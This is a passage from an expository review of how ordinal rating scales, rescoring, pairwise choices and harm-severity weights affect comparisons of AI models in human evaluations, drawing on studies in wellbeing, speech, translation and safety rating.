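Rescoring can reverse the sign of only one of these effects, that of education, at a cost of 0.34. The ratios are much less certain. With equal gaps between categories, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more per year to make up for being unemployed. Under plausible rescorings, this figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. The ratio for having a partner can double across its range. With over a million respondents, sampling error is tiny, so these ranges come almost entirely from the spacing of the categories.

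Kaiser and Lepinteur also use this survey to show how easily a result can lose significance, reporting that the difference between white and non-white respondents becomes insignificant at a cost of only 0.02. This figure is probably a mistake, since the same table shows that even at a cost of 0.20 the difference is at least 0.14 times the income effect, which is many standard errors from zero.

### Which results hold up

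The best predictor of a stable sign is the *t*-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error. Coefficients with a *t*-statistic about 4.6 times as large were 27 percentage points less likely to be reversible, and those that were still reversible needed a cost 0.19 higher to reverse. Noise is probably part of the explanation, because when an effect is small compared with its sampling error, chance alone can give it opposite signs at different category boundaries.

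Larger samples make coefficients harder to reverse by raising the *t*-statistic. But among coefficients with the same *t*-statistic, those from samples about nine times as large were 3 percentage points more likely to be reversible, and the cost of reversing them was 0.04 lower. This makes sense because, at the same *t*-statistic, an effect from a larger sample is usually smaller.

Reversibility also depends on the source of the variation. Kaiser and Lepinteur grouped natural experiments, randomised trials and policy reforms, in which something other than people's own circumstances or choices decides who is affected. Coefficients from this group were 17 percentage points less likely to be reversible than those for ordinary personal characteristics, and 9 points less likely at the same *t*-statistic. The difference remained when they compared coefficients within the same article.

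Sensitivity to category spacing does not seem peculiar to wellbeing. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 23,104 coefficients from 16 articles that used rating scales for other subjects, all published in the five leading economics journals. If the spacing can be as unequal as needed, rescoring can reverse 58% of the coefficients for trust, 56% for willingness to take risks and 44% for political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same journals. The figure is 47% for a mixed group of other subjects, which includes a study in which employers rated résumés. Rating résumés is closer to evaluating AI outputs than rating one's own life is, but there is no separate figure for that study.

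### What carries over to comparisons of AI models

The algebra of reversals is the same for AI ratings, but the reversal percentages do not carry over, because WellBase consists mostly of control variables in surveys and its limit of 0.20 comes from life satisfaction. The predictors of robustness are more useful for AI ratings than the percentages.

An advantage of AI model evaluations is that the same people can rate every model's answers to the same prompts, so no model looks better because of easier prompts or more lenient raters. This does not remove real differences that point in opposite directions. If a new model writes more excellent answers than the old one but also fails more often, their cumulative rating distributions will cross even in a perfectly randomised test.

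Close variants of a model, which developers often compare, are a harder case because a large enough evaluation will make almost any difference between them statistically significant. The WellBase results suggest that such leads are more fragile than their *p*-values imply. A large improvement at every category boundary is much more reliable than a small lead that reaches significance only because of the number of ratings.

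Reversals are possible less often on a scale with five categories than on one with 11, because the models' shares can cross at only four boundaries instead of ten. Consistent with this, Kaiser and Lepinteur found in 2025 that continuous measures of satisfaction were generally more prone to sign reversals than whole-number ratings of it. However, a coarser scale can also hide a crossing within a category.

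When a reversal is possible, however, raters' actual gaps are more likely to cause it on a scale with fewer categories. WellBase assumes the worst pattern of gaps for each result, while real gaps may follow any pattern. On an 11-category scale, a random pattern typically shifts a lead by about a third as much as the worst pattern with the same cost. On a five-category scale, it shifts the lead by about 58% as much, because four gaps can be unequal in fewer ways than ten.

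Ratings near the top of the scale cause problems when a model also has rare failures. For example, two hypothetical models might receive mostly 4s and 5s for their answers.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 1% | 3% | 30% | 64% | 4.53 |
| Q | 0% | 1% | 3% | 40% | 56% | 4.51 |

P gets more 5s than Q, but it also gets some 1s, while Q gets none. P's whole lead comes from the step between 4 and 5, and it disappears if that gap is three-quarters the size of the others, a change with a nonlinearity cost of only 0.07. If P had no extra low ratings, its lead would survive any rescoring that kept the categories in order, however close to the top both models were. Kaiser and Lepinteur did not test whether ratings near the top make reversals more likely, so WellBase provides no direct evidence on this.

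### Rescoring in AI studies

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) asserts, citing earlier work, that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data and that this produces "systematic inversions in estimated effects". The WellBase results support the more limited claim that inversions are often possible but, under mild rescoring, mostly affect weak results. The small, non-significant lead of the chatbot that answered cancer patients fits this pattern.

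A few studies have rescored their own ratings. *RbtAct* (2026) evaluates a system that writes peer-review feedback, which people rated from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for how easy it was to act on. To check the averages, the study also calculated ridit scores. A category's ridit is the share of all ratings below it plus half the share inside it. The main conclusions held with ridit scores and with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, although that test does not fully avoid assuming known distances between categories either.

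Ridits can depart substantially from equal gaps. If 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20% of all ratings fall in the five categories, the ridits are 0.025, 0.10, 0.275, 0.60 and 0.90, which have a cost of 0.27. But ridits are only one alternative numbering, and they place categories far apart because raters use them often, not because raters see a large difference in quality between them. A result that holds under ridits can still reverse under a numbering closer to equal gaps.

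In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) also tried other order-preserving numberings of a five-category scale, to see how sensitive their results were to the choice. They were studying whether language models change their judgments because of new evidence or pressure from a user, and the models used the scale to give recommendations from strongly against to strongly in favour. The main analysis needs no numbering, because it compares pairs of answers from two conditions and subtracts the share in which the first is lower from the share in which it is higher. The alternative numberings were tried on a separate set of eight scenarios. The answers came from language models, so this check cannot show how human raters space the categories, but evaluators could run it on human ratings if they have the count for each category.

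## Controlled tests of rating methods on AI outputs

Rescoring changes the numbers after the raters have finished, so it cannot show whether the same people would have judged the models differently if asked another way. Several experiments test this by having people judge the same AI outputs with two or more methods, or with the same method but alongside different outputs. Most were designed to find which method ranks systems most consistently, but their results also show how much the sizes of the differences between systems depend on the method.

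### Stories from four sizes of GPT-3

In 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky followed their criticism of 5-point scales with an experiment on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model with four sizes: ada (the smallest), babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowdworkers each read 25 short stories. For each of five prompts, they read one story by each model and one by a human. They estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, and then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat ada, and the human and davinci to tie.

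| Question: is the first writer better? | Expected answer | Average estimated chance | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada or human | no | 42% † | −0.82 † |
| babbage or ada | yes | 69% † | +0.64 † |
| curie or babbage | yes | 63% † | +0.32 |
| davinci or curie | yes | 57.5% † | +0.24 |
| human or davinci | no difference | 54% | −0.39 † |

† Significant at the 10% level after correction for multiple comparisons.

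The estimated chances matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the ratings misrepresent what people prefer. Unequal gaps between rating categories could have contributed to the mismatches, but the experiment is weak evidence that they did. All three rating differences between GPT-3 models had the expected sign, and two of them failed to match only because they were not statistically significant. The two methods also differed in the amount of evidence about each writer, since each estimated chance drew on five stories per writer and each rating on only one.

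Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject a shortage of data as the explanation because they calculate that every test had a power of almost 1, meaning it was nearly certain to detect a real difference. That cannot be right for the two statistically insignificant differences, because they calculated power from the observed differences, and power calculated this way is below about one half whenever a result is not significant.

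The expected tie between davinci and the human is also doubtful. It is based on an earlier finding that people could not tell which texts davinci had written, but people can prefer one text to another without knowing who wrote it. Editing may also have made the human stories worse, since the experimenters cut them to the length of the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, and some probably lost their endings.

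The estimated chances are also inconsistent. If the human is at least as good as davinci, and the GPT-3 sizes rank davinci, curie, babbage, ada from best to worst, the human should have a better chance against ada than babbage does. But the crowdworkers gave the human a 58% chance against ada and babbage 69%. The wording of the questions may be responsible, because a habit of answering above 50% would help to produce the expected answer in the three questions about neighbouring GPT-3 sizes and would hide part of the human's lead over ada. In a second experiment, on images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked every question in both directions and found this habit among people whose two answers contradicted each other. They excluded those people from that experiment, but the story experiment had no such check.

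An estimated chance also doesn't measure how much better a writer is. In the image experiment, people's estimates generally moved further from 50% when they saw more examples, so the 69% for babbage partly reflects the decision to show five stories. Such figures therefore can't be converted into a gain ratio. Separating the effects of the question and of unequal gaps between categories would require asking the same question about the same stories and changing only the numbers assigned to the categories.

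### Speech systems in narrower company

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, kept the scale and changed the set of systems. They started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis and voice-conversion systems, in five categories from "very bad" to "very good". Two hundred new listeners then took part in four more tests, each limited to the best sources from the original. Five of the top 11 sources were recordings of natural speech.

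| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original order of the top 11 | Largest fall in a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | | |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

Listeners tend to use the whole scale, regardless of the quality of the samples. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems, but some listeners did when they heard only those 11. The system that fell by 1.28 points came last in that group. The averages at the top hardly changed, and the largest rise in any test was 0.15. Listeners still chose the high categories more often than the low ones, so absolute quality still had some influence on their ratings.

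The number of significant pairs rose from 2 to 25 out of a possible 55. More data cannot fully explain the increase, because the test with 93 systems found 11 significant pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original test. The two pairs that were significant at first kept their order and stayed significant. Ranks changed only between systems that the original test had not clearly separated, so the low correlation in the last row mostly reflects that test's imprecision in ordering the top 11.

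The well-supported differences therefore kept their signs, but the difference in quality represented by one point on the scale changed. This affects comparisons of gains from separate evaluations. Suppose a developer tests version 2 against version 1 alongside many weak models and finds a gain of 0.2 points, then tests version 3 against version 2 alongside only strong models and finds a gain of 0.4. The second gain looks twice as large, but the two are equal if raters in the second test spread the same range of quality over twice as much of the scale. Equal gaps between rating categories would not solve this problem, because the gaps could be equal within each test and still differ in size between tests.

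Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech system, may show this effect over time. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the system averaged 4.53 in a 2018 study, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, though the listeners, sentences and technical set-ups also changed. They also describe a better-controlled comparison, in which researchers re-rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than before and kept their order, but one previously significant difference between two of them was no longer significant.

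The safest way to compare the two gains is to rate all three versions in one test. If raters stretch the scale evenly, both gains grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If a joint test isn't possible, the developer can include two older models in both tests. If those models are 0.3 points apart in the first test and 0.6 in the second, a point in the second test represents about half as much quality. This conversion assumes an even stretch, so it works best when the older models are close in quality to the new ones.

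Speech researchers often add fixed reference samples for the same purpose. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that without such anchors, scores are relative even when listeners hear several samples side by side. But a reference can also distort scores. In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), speech systems scored between 60 and 80 out of 100 when rated alongside a human recording, which scored in the "excellent" range. In direct comparisons, listeners clearly preferred the synthetic voice in some cases. The study suggests that listeners mark down anything that differs from the reference, even improvements.

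### How many outputs raters see at once

Recent work on translation found that showing other outputs alongside the one being scored had a much smaller effect. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score, from 0 to 100, English-to-Japanese translations by nine AI systems and a human. The translators saw one to four translations at a time. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average.

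This effect was probably small because the instructions described what each band of scores meant and because each translator eventually saw all ten versions of a document, however many appeared per screen. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the other versions on the same screen, while the speech experiment changed the whole set of systems.

The number of translations on screen still affected the sizes of the leads.

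| Lead of Gemini 2.5 Pro over | One at a time | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Command A | 3.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Laniqo | 22.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 16.5 |

The top two systems and the bottom two were the same in every condition. When translators saw one version at a time, Gemini's lead over the human translation was larger than its lead over Command A, but when they saw four, it was only a third as large as the lead over Command A. The human translation rose from fifth place to third. The test had 97 passages, so chance may explain part of these shifts. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three versions at a time, which gave the best agreement between translators and cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54.

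### Ratings compared with rankings and choices

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) compared rating and ranking as ways to evaluate automatic summaries. For each of 100 news articles, it used one summary from each of four systems and the article's reference summary. Some crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and others ranked the five summaries of an article from best to worst.

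They did this once for coherence and once for repetition.

The two methods put the systems in the same order, except for swaps between systems that were not significantly different. They agreed less on the relative sizes of the gaps between systems. For coherence, the best system, BART, beat the worst by 1.73 rating points, and the second-best beat the worst by 1.29, a ratio of 1.3. In average ranks, the same gaps were 2.38 and 1.43 places, a ratio of 1.7. Ranks depend even more directly than ratings on which other systems are included, because an average rank only counts how many of the other summaries a system beats.

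Steen and Markert measured reliability by repeatedly splitting each study into two halves with different raters and articles and correlating the systems' scores across the halves. Rankings were slightly more reliable than ratings for coherence (0.98 against 0.96) and less reliable for repetition (0.91 against 0.95). Most summaries had no repetition and were rated 7, but people ranking them could not declare a tie, so they had to put equally good summaries in some order. The same problem would arise in a safety evaluation where most outputs are harmless.

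*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. People rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two or called them equal. Its headline result was that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one method produced a tie and the other did not. Across 500 pairs, the methods agreed 40.6% of the time and produced opposite preferences 14.2% of the time.

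Much of the disagreement between ratings and choices was probably noise, since the two methods disagreed no more than different people did. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings and choices agreed on about 63% of pairs.

The relative sizes of improvements were much less stable. Bansal and colleagues built two variants of Alpaca that used a scoring model to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. The scoring model was trained on ratings for one variant and on choices for the other. They measured how often each variant beat a fixed OpenAI model.

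| How people judged the answers | Gain of the ratings-trained variant | Gain of the choices-trained variant | Gain ratio (second ÷ first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points | 2.1 |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points | 0.9 |

Unequal gaps between rating categories cannot explain this change, because a win rate based on ratings depends only on which answer is rated higher. The different question may explain some of it, and chance may also explain some, since a gain measured on 553 prompts can have a standard error of nearly 3 points.

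*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison. Professional translators judged ten pairs of translation systems in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations. The same three people judged each translation by all three methods.

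All three methods favored the same system in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, one system led significantly under both forms of error marking, while the other had a small, insignificant lead under choices. Six of the ten differences were significant at the 5% level under each form of error marking, compared with eight under choices.

The size of the difference between two systems again varied more across methods than its direction did. In two Chinese-to-English comparisons, ONLINE-M beat one system and HW-TSC beat another. When evaluators marked errors in one translation at a time, ONLINE-M's lead was 15 times as large as HW-TSC's (0.30 against 0.02). When they chose between translations, it was 1.6 times as large (0.30 against 0.19). The ratio of 15 is unreliable because a measured lead of 0.02 could easily reflect no real difference, but an evaluator who used only one method would not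 know that the other gave such a different result.

### What pairwise choice avoids

Strict and lenient raters can make the same choice between two answers without agreeing on what a 4 means. Choices can also distinguish answers that receive the same rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two language-model answers from 1 to 5 and then said which was better. They still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

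Experts may also agree more closely when they make choices than when they give ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Agreement between experts' rankings, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for choices and 0.70 for ratings. Choices kept this advantage when the number of judgments was equal. The study used paintings rather than AI outputs, but few studies match the people, items and questions so closely across methods.

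People choosing between outputs may still judge them on the wrong quality. Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* that the singer's identity may sway listeners when they choose the closer match to a singing style.

### The spacing hidden in a win rate

Win rates don't require assigning numbers to rating categories, but they still weight some improvements more than others. In the earlier three-model table, variants B and C both dominate baseline A. If a rater sees one random answer from each of two models, prefers the one in the higher category and splits ties evenly, B beats A 56.8% of the time and C beats A 54.6%. Measured from 50%, B's gain is 1.47 times C's.

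These win rates equal the average ratings B and C would have if each category's number were its ridit score, calculated from A's ratings alone. A win rate against a baseline therefore still implies gaps between categories, and their widths depend on how often the baseline's answers fall in each category.

This rule works poorly for severe failures. If 2% of a baseline's answers are dangerous and a new version replaces them with typical answers, its win rate against the baseline rises only from 50% to about 51%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly object that a model can win more than half of all comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

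### Strength scales

Evaluators often convert choices into a score for each model. *HEART* (2026), which compares people with 16 language models at giving emotional support, had judges compare replies on a five-point preference scale. It then used the Bradley–Terry model to produce scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. The model gives each competitor *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

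A win rate of *p* thus corresponds to a lead in strength of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). When two models have different win rates against the same baseline, this formula affects the ratio of their gains but not their order. A common alternative uses a normal curve instead.

| Win rates of two variants over the same baseline | Ratio of win rates above 50% | Ratio of Bradley–Terry strengths | Ratio of strengths under a normal curve |
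|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 95% and 60% | 4.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Strength also mixes the size of an improvement with its consistency. A variant that is slightly better on every prompt wins every comparison, so its estimated strength grows without limit. One that is much better on 70% of prompts but slightly worse on the rest gets a modest strength, even if its average quality is far higher.

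Zhao and colleagues tried to give such scores a meaningful unit. They calculated strengths from the same choices in two ways and converted both to a 1-to-5 scale, anchored by paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. But the anchors' values come from the rating scale, so any unevenness in the gaps between its categories carries over to the final scores.

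### Labels such as "slightly better"

Graded choices are meant to recover the size of a preference. Wang and colleagues let annotators call an answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They scored these labels 1, 2 and 3, or −1, −2 and −3 when the first answer won, and averaged the scores across annotators. Song and colleagues deducted one point for a worse translation and two for a much worse one. Both schemes assume equal steps between labels that describe differences, which brings back an assumption that pairwise choice seemed to avoid.

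The meaning of the labels may also vary between groups of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains graded choices for 40,476 pairs of language-model answers. Annotators from one company mostly gave firm judgments on general, science and coding prompts, while those from another more often chose "slightly better" on multilingual prompts. The companies may have trained annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. Either way, the average strength of preference cannot safely be compared between the two groups.

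A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that the labels "much better" and "slightly better" carry some information. Ten people made the same comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

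The annotations from Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Helpfulness ratings differed by one point in 58% of slight preferences and by three or four points in 93% of strong preferences. The dataset is public and contains both ratings and preferences, so it could also be used to test whether the gaps between rating categories are equal. If annotators more often say "better" or "much better" when the ratings are 4 and 5 than when they are 2 and 3, the gap between 4 and 5 is probably wider. However, annotators gave their ratings first and may have chosen preference labels to match, which would make the gaps look more equal than they are.

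## How raters differ in their use of safety scales

In many safety evaluations most answers are harmless, so a model's average harm rating depends on a few bad ones. Suppose raters score harm from 0 to 4. Variant X gets a score of 1 on 10% of its answers, variant Y gets a score of 4 on 2% of its answers, and every other answer gets a 0.

| Numbers for severities 0 to 4 | Nonlinearity cost | Average harm of X | Average harm of Y |
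|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0.8, 1.87, 2.93, 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Y looks safer than X when the gaps between ratings are equal. The order reverses when the step from 0 to 1 takes up less than 20% of the scale instead of 25%, a change with a nonlinearity cost of only 0.07. Neither variant dominates the other, because X has more answers rated above 0 and Y has more rated above 1, 2 and 3.

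### How much a severe harm should count

X and Y tie if one answer rated 4 is as bad as five answers rated 1. If the gaps between ratings were equal, a 4 would be only as bad as four 1s. Anyone who thinks a 4 is worse than five 1s should prefer X. The break-even point is uncertain because of sampling error. With 1,000 answers from Y, its true rate of 4s could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 9 answers rated 1.

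Equal steps are especially implausible on a scale of medical harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted harmful recommendations into the World Health Organization's classes of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. A mild harm needs at most minimal intervention, such as extra observation or minor treatment. If an evaluator numbered these classes 0 to 4 and averaged them, one death would count the same as four mild harms.

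Some evaluators choose unequal weights instead. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations and gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. With harmless actions weighted 0, this scale has a nonlinearity cost of 0.54, far above the 0.15 to 0.20 that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured for life satisfaction. If X's failures were mild and Y's severe, Y's harm score would be almost five times X's.

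Wu and colleagues picked the lowest weights at which small changes in the weights barely altered the ranking of models. This stability doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, because a ranking can also be stable when one class of error outweighs the others.

Evaluators can measure how often advice rated 4 leads to injury or death, but the weight also depends on their values. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes using only the order of severities, since the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be measurable. An evaluator who uses only the order cannot rank X and Y, so they have to report the two failure rates and leave the choice to the reader.

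Developers face this choice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two OpenAI models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse dangerous requests, while the other learned to give whatever help it safely could. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the second model gave unsafe answers slightly more often, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe. A language model graded severity on a four-level scale that combined how bad a harm would be with how likely it was. The top level therefore includes both unlikely catastrophes and very likely moderate harms, which makes it even harder to decide how much weight that level should get.

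The rule for resolving disagreements between raters also affects how many harms get the most severe rating. In the study that used the World Health Organization's classes, the researchers kept the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a level. If each rater independently recognised 80% of severe errors, keeping the more severe of two labels would record 96% of them as severe, while requiring three raters to agree would record 51%.

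### Whether higher scores mean more severe harm

Averaging harm scores makes sense only if higher scores go with more severe harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures of this at Google DeepMind and Google Research. They assume that item *i* has a true severity *V*ᵢ, which rater *j* perceives as

*V*ᵢⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*V*ᵢ)

where each rater has their own function *f*ⱼ. The more severe an item seems to a rater, the more likely that rater is to give it at least a 1, at least a 2, and so on. Mishra and colleagues deliberately don't assume that raters share a common scale, because that would turn real differences between groups into apparent errors.

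True severity can't be observed, so the scores are compared with a yes-or-no reference that flags some items as harmful. The reference has two versions, one from trained raters who follow written guidelines and one from crowd raters outside the group being tested.

Their first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether each higher score goes with a larger share of flagged items. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of items with score *s* that the reference flags. For a scale from 0 to 4,

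monotonic precision area = ⅙ Σₛ Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₛ₎ [*p*(*s*) − max(*p*(0), …, *p*(*i*))]

The factor of ⅙ makes the highest possible value 1, and negative totals count as 0. If the flagged shares at scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the result is 0.60. If the shares at scores 1 and 2 are swapped, so that a 2 is less likely than a 1 to mean harm, the result falls to 0.47.

The other measure, weighted recall area, tests how well the scores separate flagged items from the rest:

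weighted recall area = Σₛ *P*(score < *s* | not flagged) × *P*(score = *s* | flagged)

Separation is the chance that a random flagged item gets a strictly higher score than a random unflagged one. In simulations, raters who lowered some of their scores lost separation but kept most of the ordering. Raters who gave severe items random scores above 0, and everything else a 0, kept separation but lost much of the ordering.

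Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to two public datasets. The first comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), in which 637 people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity rated AI-generated images and their prompts from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Agreement was low (0.24, where 1 is perfect), partly because the researchers favored images on which trained raters had already disagreed. The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments, rather than AI outputs, rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity.

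When the reference came from trained raters, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the weakest ordering on the images, but they separated flagged from unflagged images about as well as other groups. When the reference came from the crowd, the Black groups were lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does. A low value can therefore reflect a different view of harm rather than careless rating. They warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

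The toxicity ratings of LGBTQ+ raters and of people who considered religion important matched the crowd's ordering less closely. People aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined.

The ordering measure against the trained raters' labels also varied by type of harm. For sexual images, it was 0.45 for White raters and 0.34 for Latinx raters. For images showing bias, it was between 0.18 and 0.21 for all five ethnic groups, so a higher bias score from any of these groups was a weak sign that an image would count as harmful under the guidelines.

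Neither measure shows the size of the gaps between scores, since renumbering the scale from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 leaves both unchanged. The rise in the flagged share from one score to the next isn't a reliable measure of a gap either, because it also depends on how strict the reference is. If new guidelines flagged only the most serious images, most of the rise would move to the top of the scale, even if the raters gave every image the same score as before.

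The measures can still identify questionable steps on the scale. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the flagged share did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. An average treats that distance as half the scale, although it corresponds to little difference under the guidelines.

The same rater can also use the scale differently for different questions. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), 79% of people who rated AI-generated images gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and 24% did so by more than half a point. Rastogi and colleagues found that the choice of question also changes the differences between groups. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 for harm to themselves and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. These probabilities depend only on the order of the scores, so unequal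 gaps between scale points cannot explain the change.

### When each rater has different gaps

Rescoring usually assumes all raters have the same gaps between scale points. If they don't, even dominance may not determine the sign of a comparison. Suppose two people rate the helpfulness of models A and B from 1 to 5.

| | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 2 | A |
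| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | |

Rater 1 prefers B by one step and rater 2 prefers A by two, so A has the higher average. Both models received one 4, but A's other rating is a 3 and B's is a 2. No rescoring can therefore put B ahead if it keeps the scale in order and is the same for both raters.

But rater 1 may compress the scale, so that a single step stands for a large difference in quality, while rater 2 moves two steps for a small one. With separate gaps for each rater,

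difference in averages = average over raters of Σ *g*ᵣₖ*D*ᵣₖ

where *g*ᵣₖ is rater *r*'s gap above category *k* and *D*ᵣₖ is the difference between the models' exceedance shares in that rater's own ratings. The sign is certain only if no rater's *D*ᵣₖ favors B and at least one favors A. This is a much stricter condition than dominance in the pooled ratings.

The models in the table tie if the gap between 3 and 4 takes up 37% of rater 1's scale and the two gaps between 2 and 4 together take up 37% of rater 2's. Each rater then has a nonlinearity cost of about 0.15, which is no more than the average for individuals who rated their own lives.

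Plant (2020) points out in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* that such differences partly cancel out in a large panel, but any unevenness that the raters share remains. The differences also do not cancel out if scale use is correlated with preferences, for example if the people most troubled by biased images also use the widest range of scores.

Plant still argues that people probably use scales in similar ways. Raters want others to understand them but cannot agree on a scale in advance, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose. Plant expects them to settle on equal steps between the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice. Plant makes this argument about wellbeing, but it also seems reasonable for helpfulness. It is weaker for harm, because raters may have very different ideas of the worst answer a model could give.

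Examples can give raters common endpoints. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, building on a proof from 2003, show that shared endpoints make averages across raters meaningful if each person's scores already measure differences correctly. The examples do not ensure that they do, and Li and colleagues told participants to place everything in between according to their own values.

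Evaluators also cannot easily predict who will rate harshly. In the same study, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while prompt features explained 27%.

### Limits of standardising by rater

Standardising a rater's scores means subtracting the rater's average from each score and dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation. If a rater reports *a* + *b* × quality, with *b* positive, standardising removes both *a* and *b*. In the next table, three raters score the same five answers from 0 to 10.

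| | Original scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
| Rater 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
| Rater 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | −0.95, −0.63, −0.32, 0, 1.90 |

Raters 1 and 2 differ only in how far they shift and stretch the scale, so their standardised scores match. Rater 3 puts the last two answers six times as far apart as any other neighbouring pair, and standardising leaves that ratio unchanged.

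Standardising can be especially misleading for harm ratings. Suppose one person rates 49 answers 0 and one answer 1, while another rates 49 answers 0 and one answer 4. Each rater's one harmful answer gets a standardised score of 7.0, so a minor harm and a severe one get the same score. If the raters judged different answers, standardising has removed the difference in severity that a safety evaluation should find.

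Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a similar problem in scientific peer review. They quote the program chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

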